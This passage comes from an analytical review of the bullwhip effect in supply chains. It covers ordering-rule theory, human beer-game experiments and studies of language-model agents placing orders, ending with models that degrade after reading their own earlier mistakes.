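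Helbing and Lämmer, in *Supply and Production Networks*, call this a convective instability, because the disturbance grows as it travels but dies out at each place it passes. In their model of a supply chain, the growth is a resonance. Each producer responds most strongly to variations in demand near its natural rhythm, and these variations grow from one producer to the next. Helbing and Lämmer also find that networks with more complicated connections can be unstable over time, even if each unit would settle down on its own. A chain is therefore the easier case, since a disturbance can return to where it started in a network where a supplier also buys from its own customers.

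Variation in the whole chain may be hard to predict from measurements of one tier. When customer demand is random, the retailer in the table has a bullwhip ratio of 5. Four such tiers have a ratio of 1,921, about three times the 625 (5⁴) found by multiplying their individual ratios. This is because each tier turns random demand into a more regular pattern, which the next tier amplifies more strongly. The worst case is a wave that repeats every four periods, which triples in height at every tier.

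The opposite error is also possible. Ouyang and Daganzo simulate a different ordering rule with demand that contains a small slow wave and a larger fast one. The first agent dampens the fast wave but enlarges the slow one by nearly half. The total variance falls from 2.50 to 1.23, so a test of that agent alone would suggest that it dampens disturbances. After two more identical agents, the variance is 4.92. Tests of an agent meant for a chain should therefore use waves of many lengths or several copies of the agent in a row. The same problem affects bullwhip ratios measured at a single company.

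Ouyang and Daganzo give an ordering rule that never amplifies any pattern of demand. Each agent orders half of its own last order, plus 30% of the latest order it received and 20% of the one before. But orders then follow a lasting rise in demand so slowly that, with a delivery time of two periods, a rise of 10 units a period leaves 44 fewer units on the shelf. They also prove that if agents with identical rules aim for more stock and a larger supply line when demand is higher, their chain must amplify some pattern of demand, unless buyers announce their orders in advance.

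In *Order volatility and supply chain costs*, Chen and Samroengraja model a factory with limited capacity that supplies several shops. They find that a strategy that makes the factory's incoming orders less volatile doesn't necessarily lower the supply chain's total cost.

### Variation that the agents add themselves

Up to this point the same demand has always produced the same orders, which isn't true of language-model agents. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long and colleagues divide the variance of a tier's orders into two parts:

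variance of orders = variance caused by demand + variance caused by decisions

The demand part is how much orders, averaged over many runs with the same customer demand, vary from one demand pattern to another. The decision part is how much orders differ between runs with identical demand, averaged over demand patterns. The decision bullwhip is the growth of the decision part along the chain.

Their model gives each tier an order-up-to rule. Every period the agent moves its forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the latest order it received. Its target is θ times the forecast, plus a random error that stands for the language model's inconsistency. With a delivery time of two periods, θ would usually be 3. The demand part then grows at each tier by a factor of at least

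Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2−λ)

Chen and colleagues derived the same formula for exponential smoothing, writing L for θ. For θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 1 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.6. Customer demand with a variance of 1 therefore adds at least 2.6⁴, or about 46, to the variance of orders at tier four.

Each error an agent makes disturbs two of its own orders. Suppose a retailer's agent orders 10 extra units for no reason. Next period its target is back to normal, but the extra units are already on the way, so it orders 10 fewer. Random errors with variance σ² therefore add 2σ² to the variance of the agent's orders. Agents at higher tiers cannot distinguish these changes from real demand, so each tier multiplies the added variance by at least Γ. Errors with a variance of 1 at tier one add at least 2 × 2.6³, or about 35, to the variance at tier four. If all four agents make errors of that size, the total is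 at least 56, and most of it comes from the retailer.

Slower forecasts do less to limit variation from errors than variation from demand. As λ approaches zero, Γ approaches 1 and variations in demand pass along the chain almost unchanged, but each agent's errors still add 2σ². When σ² is 1, these additions total about 8 by tier four.

Long and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed pattern of demand, the decision part at any tier never shrinks from one period to the next. It eventually levels off. At tier one it rises from σ² to 2σ² after one period and stays there, and tiers further up the chain take longer. If the differences between runs of real agents keep growing for many weeks, this linear model can't fully explain them.

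The proofs also assume that agents can place negative orders, which soon becomes a problem in the beer game. Customers there buy 4 cases a week at first, and a variance of 35 means a standard deviation of about 6 cases, so the factory's orders would often have to be negative. Chen and colleagues' chapter describes simulations in which allowing negative orders makes little difference, and Lee and colleagues expect it to matter little when demand is large compared with its variation. Neither argument covers swings larger than average demand. Ouyang and Daganzo treat linear rules as a guide to how a more complicated system responds to small disturbances, and the figure of 35 seems best read the same way.

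Another assumption is that the errors are independent between agents and over time, which is doubtful if every tier runs the same language model with a similar prompt. Shared errors can raise or lower the variance, depending on their timing. With θ = 3, λ = 0.2 and errors of variance 1 at both of the first two tiers, the variance at tier two is 7.5 if the errors are independent. If both agents make the same error in the same period, it falls to 4.3, because the upstream agent is already correcting its own error when the downstream agent's extra order reaches it. If the upstream agent makes the error one period later, the two effects coincide and the variance is 14.2. An error that persists for a whole run barely affects the variance of orders over time, since an agent whose target is always 10 units too high just holds 10 extra units.

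The model also leaves out capacity limits. It fixes delivery times and assumes that an outside supplier fills the last tier's orders in full. A real supplier that receives inflated orders may run out, which lengthens everyone's delay and gives buyers a reason to inflate their orders further. A production cap would limit the factory's output but not the size of the other agents' orders.

The most important assumption is the ordering rule, which Long and colleagues don't claim language models follow. The exponential growth in their theorems depends on every agent updating its forecast and target in a way that amplifies variation. If the agents used Ouyang and Daganzo's smooth rule instead, an error at tier one would not grow as it moved up the chain. The theorems therefore can't establish that language-model agents amplify their own errors. Testing that requires experiments with the agents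 themselves.

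## Experiments with people managing delayed systems

The theory predicts how a chain will behave if its agents follow a given ordering rule. Over four years, Sterman collected the records of 48 beer games to find out what rule people follow. Players kept the records by hand, and he discarded every game with substantial bookkeeping errors. That left 11 games with 44 players, who were MIT students, executives on short courses and senior executives of a large computer firm. The games with the largest swings were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the remaining sample slightly favours the better players.

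### Ten times the necessary cost

The average team's costs were $2,028. Sterman then simulated the game with all four tiers following his ordering rule, using the best fixed values he could find and no more information than the players had. The simulated team's costs were $204.

After customers' orders rose from 4 cases a week to 8, retailers' orders peaked at 15 cases a week on average, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32. The factories peaked in week 20, 15 weeks after the change. Players first ran out of beer, and their backlog peaked at 35 cases on average. Some weeks later they had a surplus, which peaked at 40. The variance of the factories' orders was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders and 45 times that of customer demand.

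Some of this amplification was unavoidable. When demand rises permanently and deliveries take weeks, the stock falls, and a player can rebuild it only by temporarily ordering more than customers buy. Many people don't see this even without time pressure. Sterman's survey describes a test in which 225 graduate students at MIT sketched a factory's production after a lasting 10% rise in orders, with a four-week lag. Only 44% drew production rising above the new level of orders. People who miss this may also mistake a customer's temporary restocking for lasting demand. But the simulated team had to rebuild its stocks too, so restocking can't explain why the players' costs were ten times higher than the simulated team's.

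### Measuring the supply-line weight

Sterman fitted his rule to each player separately, estimating four unknowns: α, β, a combined target for stock and supply line, and the speed at which the player's forecast followed incoming orders. A computer tried a grid of values and kept the set whose predicted orders had the smallest total squared error. On average, the fitted rule explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders. It explained less than half for only 6 of the 44 players.

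The mean α was 0.26 and the mean β was 0.34, both far below the best value of 1. Only five players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. Players also seem to have underestimated how much beer they needed on order. The estimates imply a target of about 8 cases, although a four-week wait requires 16 even at the original demand of 4 cases a week.

These values made a large difference at two factories. The player running the "Grizzly" factory ordered 65% of any shortfall every week and ignored the supply line. That is just above the limit of 0.618 for the factory's three-week wait (d = 2 in the stability formula). When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, this player's rose from 4 to 50. The factory's stock later reached 69 cases, while the distributor was ordering about 5 a week. The player at the "Suds" factory faced a larger surge, as its distributor's orders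 peaked at 50. This player counted the whole supply line and ordered 35% of any shortfall, and the factory's orders rose by 15% less than the distributor's.

The average player was less extreme than Grizzly's. With α = 0.26, β = 0.34 and a four-week wait, a single loop overshoots but settles, because each swing is only about a sixth as large as the one before. Four such players in a row still produce a typical beer game. In his survey, Sterman prints the results of five games and challenges readers to spot the one simulated with these average values and a little random noise. Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from the chain, including suppliers running out of stock, which lengthens everyone's wait.

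A good fit doesn't prove that players think in terms of the rule, and the fitted rules predicted players' orders better than their costs. But the fitted rules help to separate the effects of bad rules from those of erratic behaviour. Sterman replaced the players with simulations of their own fitted rules, which removed the players' unexplained changes from week to week. Costs fell by only about 5%, so most of the excess cost came from following a poor rule fairly consistently.

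### Blaming the customers

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered, which only the retailers had seen. Most drew a wave that rose from 4 cases a week to a peak of between 12 and 40, then fell to between 0 and 12. Factory and distributor players tended to draw the largest waves. When he revealed the true demand, many were shocked and some refused to believe it.

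The swings in orders did not begin with the customers, though a factory player could reasonably guess that they had, since the orders reaching the factory had surged and collapsed. A factory that delivers late may cause some of the surge itself, if its distributor responds by ordering more. Few players suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings.

This misattribution makes it hard to learn from the game. When asked how they could do better, many players said they wanted better forecasts of customer demand. A player who improves the forecast but keeps the same ordering rule will do badly in the next game for the same reason, and customer demand will again seem to be the cause.

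### When everyone knows the demand

Lee and colleagues excused Sterman's players on the grounds that they knew little about demand. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) had 44 business undergraduates, in 11 teams, play 48 weeks of a computer version of the game. They told everyone that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and left this written on the board. The game also excluded the other causes that Lee and colleagues describe, so the best policy was to pass on each order unchanged. Each player earned $5 plus up to $20, depending on the team's costs.

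The bullwhip effect persisted. Order variance increased in 27 of the 33 steps from one tier to the next. In a second study on the same day, another 44 students played under the same conditions but could also see a chart of all four tiers' inventories and backlogs. The table compares the average variance of orders in both studies with Sterman's results.

| Orders placed by | Unannounced rise in demand (Sterman) | Known random demand | Known random demand, inventories shown |
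| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 1.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Retailer | 13 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| Wholesaler | 23 | 18.6 | 17.0 |
| Distributor | 45 | 47.8 | 23.2 |
| Factory | 72 | 58.0 | 36.4 |

The 6.8 is the variance of the actual sequence of customer orders. Croson and Donohue use 5.33, which would be correct if customers could order fractions of a case, so they slightly overstate the retailers' amplification.

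To measure underweighting, Croson and Donohue estimated how each player's orders responded to stock and to the supply line. In the first study, an extra case in stock reduced a player's order by 0.24 cases on average, while an extra case on order reduced it by 0.03. Under the best policy, both numbers would be 1. All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than the stock, so uncertainty about demand can't be the whole explanation, at least for these players. Dividing the two averages gives a rough β of 0.13, lower than Sterman's 0.34, although the two methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

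Showing players the inventories reduced order variance by 52% among distributors and 37% among factories, but by less than 10% among retailers and wholesalers. In the second study, 42 of the 44 players still underweighted the goods they had already ordered but not yet received. Croson and Donohue suggest that upstream players used the chart to anticipate their customers' orders, while downstream players made little use of it to judge what was on its way to them.

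The benefit of sharing inventory information is less certain than the bullwhip effect. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, repeated the comparison with 260 students in Texas and 224 in Wisconsin. Sharing lowered the median order variance from 20 to 18 in Texas and from 31 to 20 in Wisconsin, but only the Wisconsin result was statistically significant (p = 0.048, against 0.221 in Texas). A few students placed orders so large that the average variance was in the thousands. No players in the original study ordered such extreme amounts.

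### Distrust and phantom orders

Some players may order too much because they don't trust their partners. If the others order erratically, a supplier may run out, so extra stock is sensible insurance. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, call this danger coordination risk. They too found that the bullwhip effect persists without any of the usual operational causes. An earlier version of the paper, *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2004), reports tests of two remedies, one of which was holding extra stock as a buffer against partners' behaviour. Both remedies reduced the bullwhip effect without eliminating it, and neither made players pay more attention to their supply line.

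Distrust therefore seems to explain part of the amplification but not the neglect of the supply line. Experiments with a single player support this. In an earlier study by Sterman, each person managed investment in a simulated economy alone, with complete information and no time limit. The players still produced large cycles and failed to allow for investments already under way. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) also found that longer delays made people perform worse in one-person experiments. Croson and Donohue cite that work as evidence that extra information doesn't stop people from underweighting the supply line.

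A buyer who fears a shortage may also place phantom orders, ordering more than they need. Lee and colleagues showed that this can be rational when buyers compete for scarce goods. In *I’m not hoarding, I’m just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, Sterman and Dogan (2015) looked for phantom orders in a beer game where such orders could never be rational, because buyers had no rivals and everyone knew customer demand would stay constant.

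Even so, 22% of the players placed orders more than 25 times customer demand, Sterman writes in an article for MIT Sloan. Customers in the game ordered 4 cases a week, according to *When Less Leads to More* (Dogan and Sterman, 2005), so these orders were for more than 100 cases.

Phantom ordering creates a reinforcing loop. A late delivery leads a player to order more, which adds to the supplier's backlog and makes the next delivery even later. Sterman's original rule leaves out this loop because it gives each player a fixed target. Sterman and Dogan therefore fitted a more general rule that allows for hoarding and phantom orders. The estimates strongly supported it, especially for the players who placed the most extreme orders. Sterman and Dogan speculate that large incoming orders, backlogs and late deliveries caused enough stress to trigger an impulse to hoard.

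### Capacity left over after a boom

Beer-game players can eventually sell a surplus, but a company that has built too many factories may not be able to recover this way. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992), 122 MIT students, most with several years of business experience, launched a product in a simulated market. Every quarter for ten simulated years, they set a price and a target for production capacity. Building or removing capacity took a year on average and cost money. Buyers told other people about the product, so sales grew faster and faster until few potential customers remained, then fell to the level of replacement purchases.

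Paich and Sterman compared the students with a deliberately naive program. It extrapolated the latest growth in sales, aimed for half the market, adjusted for any backlog and charged 25% more than its costs. Although its rules did not account for market saturation, it earned more than the students in 492 of 565 rounds.

One student's log shows how a typical first round went. He raised his capacity target to a million units a quarter and vowed never to add more. He then raised it to 1.5 million with the same vow, and later to 5 million. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million in quarter 12, but his capacity kept growing until quarter 18, when it reached 3.7 million and orders hit their lowest point. By quarter 21, he had written "Fire the CEO" in his log and had lost $475 million.

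Students generally had too little capacity during the boom and too much afterwards. Their capacity targets responded only weakly to growing sales and backlogs. Many also matched or undercut their competitor's price while they could not fill existing orders, which attracted more buyers and made the later fall steeper. In the hardest market, where word of mouth was strong and customers rarely bought replacements, the average student lost $121 million while the program earned $229 million.

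Each student was supposed to play five rounds. Average profits rose from 13% of the program's in the first round to about 60% in the fifth, but the gap between easy and hard markets did not narrow. Paich and Sterman's fitted rules suggest that profits rose because students came to rely less on current demand and more on their memory of how large the market had become in earlier rounds. This helped because the potential market was the same size in every round. A manager launching a real new product would have no such memory.

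### Students, professionals and practice

The experimenters controlled customer demand, so they could rule it out as the source of the swings. It is less clear how far the results apply to trained, experienced staff with a job or a company at stake. Sterman's players could win only about four dollars. He cites experiments in which larger rewards did not significantly improve performance and sometimes made it worse, but no sum in these games is comparable to a manager's real incentives.

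Croson and Donohue also ran their first game with five unpaid teams from a professional association of logistics managers. Croson and Donohue excluded one team, which performed worst, because two of its members had colluded. Among the other 16 players, the variance of the factories' orders was 2.3 times that of the retailers', compared with 5.4 times for the students. The professionals responded a little less strongly to changes in their stock, which would dampen the swings, but 15 of the 16 underweighted their supply line, and by about as much as the students did. With only four teams, and many players who already knew the game, it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from professional experience.

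None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what years of practice would do. Sterman doubts that experience alone is enough. People learn to wait for a shower to warm up because the result comes quickly and they can tell they caused it, but in business the consequences may arrive after the manager who caused them has left. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993) used simulated software projects to compare ways of helping people who do not improve just by seeing their results. Participants did best with cognitive feedback, which is information about how the parts of the task affect one another, and next best with guidance given in advance.

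## Experiments with language-model agents in the beer game

Kimbrough, Wu and Zhong had artificial agents learn ordering rules for the beer game in 2002. In 2022, Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error over many simulated games. Both kinds of agent learned to order stably, but training doesn't guarantee this. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained players with two common reinforcement-learning methods, rewarding them for each tier's profit. Both sets of players amplified orders and gave too little weight to their supply line.

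A language-model agent usually gets no practice games. It reads the rules, then each week reads the new numbers and replies with an order. It has an advantage over Sterman's students because it has probably read about the beer game, the bullwhip effect and the jump in demand from 4 cases to 8. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can apply advice it probably already knows.

### Four copies of one model

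In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long and colleagues put four copies of the same model in charge of the four tiers. Each week, the prompt gives every agent its role, the costs of stock and backlog, the delivery times, its current stock and backlog, the order it has just received, the last order it placed and its last delivery. The agent replies with a number in a fixed format. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke the ordering rules in more than 25% of cases.

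An order takes one week to reach the supplier and the shipment takes two more, so about three orders are on their way at any time. The fixed part of the prompt shows only the latest order. The template has a slot for information about the supply line, but if the experimenters left it empty, an agent would have to remember earlier weeks to count its whole supply line. Some neglect of the supply line may therefore come from the harness rather than the model.

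The first comparison with people uses 20-week games. The release dates show how old each model is.

| Player | Released | Mean total cost, 20 weeks | Share of student average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 11,743 | 366% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 7,093 | 221% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 7,093 | 221% |
| Student teams | – | 3,207 | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 2,142 | 67% |
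| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2,080 | 65% |
| Qwen-3 4B | April 2025 | 728 | 23% |

The identical figures for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini may result from a copying error. Long and colleagues write that many earlier models incurred costs "an order of magnitude" higher than human teams did, but the highest figure here is 3.7 times the student average.

The last row has a more serious problem. This small model is Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the appendix table of 20-week costs. The costs in the table match the savings reported for Qwen-3 4B in the text, so the table's label is probably wrong. The discrepancy matters because Long and colleagues attribute the low costs to reasoning, meaning that a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct is an older model that was not designed for reasoning. If the table is right, the player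 with the lowest costs contradicts the study's main explanation.

The student average is also a weak benchmark. It comes from 11 teams at Georgia Tech, whose costs ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5. The median team spent 1,735, and seven of the 11 teams spent less than GPT-5 mini's average. The best team also spent less than the small Qwen model's average. Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth team as an anomaly because its costs reached 208,920. Including it would have raised the student average to about 20,350.

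GPT-5 mini's average is therefore somewhat worse than a typical student team's result but nearly ten times better than the student average, which was raised by a single disastrous game. A median for GPT-5 mini would make the comparison fairer, since a few bad runs may have raised its average as well. These numbers support the claim that it avoids disasters more strongly than the claim that it beats a competent team.

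### The same game thirty times

Long and colleagues then had three models play a 25-week game 30 times each, with the same demand, prompt and starting conditions every time.

| Model | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as share of mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

A company that chose GPT-5 mini for its average cost could, with the same setup, get a run that cost more than twice that average. The student teams' costs varied even more, with a standard deviation of about 90% of the mean in the 25-week games, but each team had different people, while every GPT-5 mini run used the same model.

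The 25-week comparison includes only six student teams. Their costs average 6,239, not the 6,739 printed in the paper, and their median is 3,528, which is again below GPT-5 mini's average. These teams averaged 2,903 after 20 weeks, so their costs more than doubled in the last five. A seventh team's costs rose from 6,258.5 in week 20 to 79,878.5 in week 25. Long and colleagues included it in the 20-week average but excluded it from the 25-week one. The models' average costs are also about twice as high in the longer games. A short trial of an ordering agent can easily miss the most expensive swings.

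To find out where the differences between runs come from, Long and colleagues compare the same week across all runs. In week 15, for example, the orders of the 30 retailers have some variance, and so do the orders of the 30 wholesalers. Two ratios then describe the agent bullwhip:

growth along the chain = variance across runs of one tier's orders ÷ variance across runs of the next tier downstream, in the same week

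growth over time = variance across runs of one tier's orders in a week ÷ the same variance one week earlier

A value above 1 means the runs are diverging. The first ratio can't use the variance of customer orders as its denominator, because those orders are the same in every run and their variance is zero.

The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares different weeks of a single run, so it can miss this problem entirely. Suppose a factory's agent orders 4 cases every week in one run and 12 every week in another. Its orders don't vary within either run, so its ordinary ratio is zero both times. Across the two runs, however, its orders have a variance of 16, and nobody could predict which order level the company would get.

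Long and colleagues plotted the orders of Qwen-3 4B, the steadiest of the three models. In week 15 the retailers' orders hardly differed between runs. The wholesalers' orders differed more, and those of the distributors and factories differed most. These differences also grew over the weeks.

Disagreement among the agents about how to respond to the jump in demand could explain the result of this test, so Long and colleagues ran the chain again with customers who ordered 4 cases every week. With this demand, a chain that starts in balance, as in the standard game, stays in balance if every agent keeps ordering 4 cases. The agents' orders still spread apart, slightly at the retailer and much more upstream and in later weeks. Only the agents' own decisions could have started this, so it is direct evidence of decision bullwhip.

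This result matters for automation because even a perfect forecast of customer demand would not remove a disturbance that the agents create themselves. The evidence is thin, however, and consists of plots without values for the two ratios, apparently from one small model. The plots agree in direction with the theorems on decision variance, but they are not enough to confirm that this variance grows exponentially along the chain.

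Random variation in the model's answers seems to be only part of the cause, since the spread persisted even when Long and colleagues used the most common of 10 or 100 answers as the order. They blame the lack of a stable ordering rule and mention agents that overreact to backlogs or neglect stock already on order. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues about the same test bed, reports that newer reasoning models often applied an order-up-to rule, while older models often gave no coherent reason for their orders.

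Both observations can be true, because an agent that names the rule correctly may still leave out part of the supply line or choose a different target every week. Changing the target in this way is the kind of random error that the theorems assume.

### Amplification within a game

*AIM-Bench* measures amplification within each game rather than differences between games. All five models it tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, amplified demand (Qwen-2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Gemini had the highest ratios of standard deviations, 19.22 and 28.61. The higher one corresponds to a variance ratio of about 819, compared with 5.5 from retailer to factory in Sterman's games.

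A ratio can be large because its denominator is tiny. If a retailer's orders have a standard deviation of 0.2 cases and the wholesaler's have one of 2 cases, the ratio is 10, although a swing of 2 cases does little harm. Gemini's high ratio therefore does not show that it is over a hundred times worse than a student. However, Gemini also had the highest average cost of the five in the beer game, 30.38 per period against 14.72 for DeepSeek-V3, so its high ratio did accompany poor results.

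Gemini did worst of the five models in the beer game, although it did well on a simpler task, the newsvendor problem. In that problem, an agent orders goods for a single selling period, finds out how much it sold and throws the rest away. People tend to order too close to average demand, and so did most of the models, but Gemini did not. No earlier order is still on its way when the agent orders again, so a company that tested Gemini only on this task would not have seen how poorly it handles delays.

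The models also ranked differently in a task with random delivery times. In the beer game, where delivery times are fixed, GPT-4o had a lower average cost than GPT-4.1 (15.14 against 20.71). In the separate task, which had one agent and random delivery times, GPT-4o had the highest average cost of the five models (1,090) and GPT-4.1 had the lowest (332). The tasks also differ in other ways, including random demand, so delivery times may not fully explain the change. Still, good results with fixed delivery times seem to be weak evidence of how an agent will perform when deliveries are sometimes late.

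The benchmark also tests agents that receive information about their partners. This information lowered Qwen-2.5's two ratios from 13.78 to 4.45 and from 23.07 to 10.73. As a ratio of variances, the first fell from about 190 to 20, which is a large improvement but still a severe amplification of demand.

GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero when it received the same information. The benchmark's developers attribute this apparently best result in the test to agents that copied their partners' actions and stopped trying other strategies. Any agent can get a ratio of zero by ordering the same amount every week. If customers buy 8 cases a week and the agent always orders 4, its backlog grows by 4 cases a week once its stock has run out. A low ratio therefore indicates good performance only if costs and backlogs are also low.

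### Models in experiments designed for people

Croson and Donohue's experiments avoid some of these problems because the best policy is known to be passing on each order unchanged. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated them with 11 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, to test whether language models can stand in for human subjects. None was a dedicated reasoning model. For each model, 11 teams of four agents played the original game, and another 11 teams could also see every tier's stock and supply line added together.

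Zhang and colleagues counted a replication as successful if sharing this information reduced order variance with a p-value below 0.01. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini passed. (The appendix also gives a significant result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which contradicts the main table.)

This standard is harsh, because the human experiments would fail it too. Croson and Donohue's original study had a p-value of 0.028, according to Jiang and colleagues, and both later replications with students also missed the threshold. Failing it therefore doesn't show that the nine models behave differently from people.

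The results for individual tiers are more informative. When GPT-4 agents could see shared information, retailers and wholesalers ordered more steadily, but the orders of distributors and factories still varied widely. Among the students in Croson and Donohue's experiment, by contrast, sharing mostly helped the distributors and factories. The smallest Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did badly at all four tiers, with p-values so close to 1 that sharing probably increased the variance of their orders.

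Zhang and colleagues suggest that upstream agents have the harder job because distorted orders, delays and backlogs have piled up by the time they decide. If so, a company can't use a successful trial at the retailer to infer how an agent will behave at the factory. It also can't assume that an agent given useful extra information will use it.

Jiang and colleagues tested newer models in a similar game that lasted 20 weeks and had the same range of demand. They compared DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Each type of team played 32 games without shared information and 32 with it. The table shows the results for teams of four identical agents next to those for the students in the two human replications.

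| Team | Median order variance | Same, with sharing | Mean total cost | Same, with sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 567 | 412 |
| Students, Texas | 20.5 | 17.6 | – | – |
| Students, Wisconsin | 30.9 | 19.8 | – | – |

The reasoning models had lower costs and steadier orders. They were also far less prone to extreme orders than the students. Yet every type of team, including the teams of four GPT-5 agents, amplified orders along the chain.

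Every type of team also underweighted its supply line, responding too weakly to outstanding orders. Jiang and colleagues tested for this much as Croson and Donohue had done with people, and found p-values below 0.001 for both model families, with and without sharing. The tests don't establish the size of the error, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 counts a third of its supply line, like Sterman's average player, or nearly all of it. The difference between the two would greatly affect stability.

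Jiang and colleagues replaced one of four weaker agents with a reasoning model in a chain whose agents shared no information. When the reasoning model was the wholesaler, distributor or factory, its own costs fell, but the whole chain's costs rose above those of four weaker agents. Using it as the retailer brought moderate improvements, and only a full team of reasoning models made a clear difference. A company that upgrades one agent in the middle of a chain might therefore see that agent's costs fall while its partners' costs rise.

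Jiang and colleagues attribute this to neglect of the supply line combined with self-interest. The self-interest explanation is doubtful because they designed the game so that each participant should minimize its own cost, and an agent that does so is following its incentives. The effect of sharing information is also hard to isolate. The prompt for the sharing condition includes every tier's stock and backlog, but it also includes an instruction to make "globally optimal decisions", which the other condition lacks. Some of the improvement may come from that instruction rather than the data.

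### Why the results differ

Both of these replications used DeepSeek-V3. Sharing information clearly helped the model in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues (p < 0.001), but in the one by Zhang and colleagues only its retailers improved significantly. The model is nominally the same, so the difference probably lies in the experiments. Jiang and colleagues ran almost three times as many teams, which makes a real effect easier to detect. They also showed the agents different information and asked them to reason step by step and make decisions that were good for the whole chain.

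The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Of Jiang and colleagues' four uniform teams, only DeepSeek-V3 would have a significant result on the comparable test at the stricter threshold of 0.01. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had p-values between 0.018 and 0.044.

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as a change of model. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gave beer-game agents different attitudes to risk. Risk-averse agents ordered extra stock to avoid running out, and their chain amplified swings in demand the most. Risk-seeking agents let their stock run down and then placed sudden large orders, which amplified the swings somewhat less. Risk-neutral agents amplified them the least. An instruction never to run out of stock may seem sensible for a single shop, but it may cause a bullwhip effect when four agents in a row follow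 it.

Long and colleagues changed only the goal in their prompt, from minimizing total costs to minimizing the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. This cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. Their table also shows that GPT-5 mini's average cost rose by 22% and the small Qwen model's by 70%, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell by 15%, which contradicts their description of the effect on more advanced models as negligible. Some of these differences may be due to chance because costs varied so much between runs, but they are large enough that a ranking of models under one prompt might change if the prompt were reworded.

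The studies also use different measures. Long and colleagues base their claim that agents can outperform people on cost, while *AIM-Bench* uses a ratio and finds that all five of its models amplify demand. Both can be true of the same agent. GPT-5 incurred lower costs than GPT-4.1 in Jiang and colleagues' games and still amplified orders. Costs depend on how much stock and backlog the swings in orders leave behind, so an agent can save money by making smaller swings while still amplifying demand.

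Newer models generally did better, but release date is a poor guide to performance. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick came out in the same month, yet GPT-4.1 mini incurred more than three times the costs of Llama 4 Maverick in the 20-week game. Size is no better a guide, since the smallest model had the lowest costs.

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, from August 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably have lower costs in the game. It is harder to guess whether they would also stop disturbing a chain that needs no correction, because GPT-5 still amplified orders despite its better reasoning. The constant-demand game is a simple way to test this. It needs no human baseline and no forecast, and any order other than 4 cases is caused by the agents rather than by customer demand.

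## Experiments with agents that work from their own earlier outputs

In the beer game, an agent's past orders return to it as deliveries. Many software agents also see their past work more directly, because the harness gives the model its own earlier messages, and agents in a team read each other's. Errors can grow in such loops even without delays. They may accumulate as each step builds on a faulty one, or spread because agents copy what they read. Keeping track of orders placed but not yet delivered helps against delay but not against accumulation or copying, so the right remedy depends on which of these an experiment shows.

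### A model that reads its own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a simple task that is hard to sustain over many turns. The prompt lists five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning and no facts beyond those in the prompt.

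Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

However, accuracy fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately. They checked whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was correct, so an old mistake couldn't make a later turn count as wrong.

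Either the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it might explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's real answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect when the history had no errors. When the history had more errors, even large models without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, made more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with another one.

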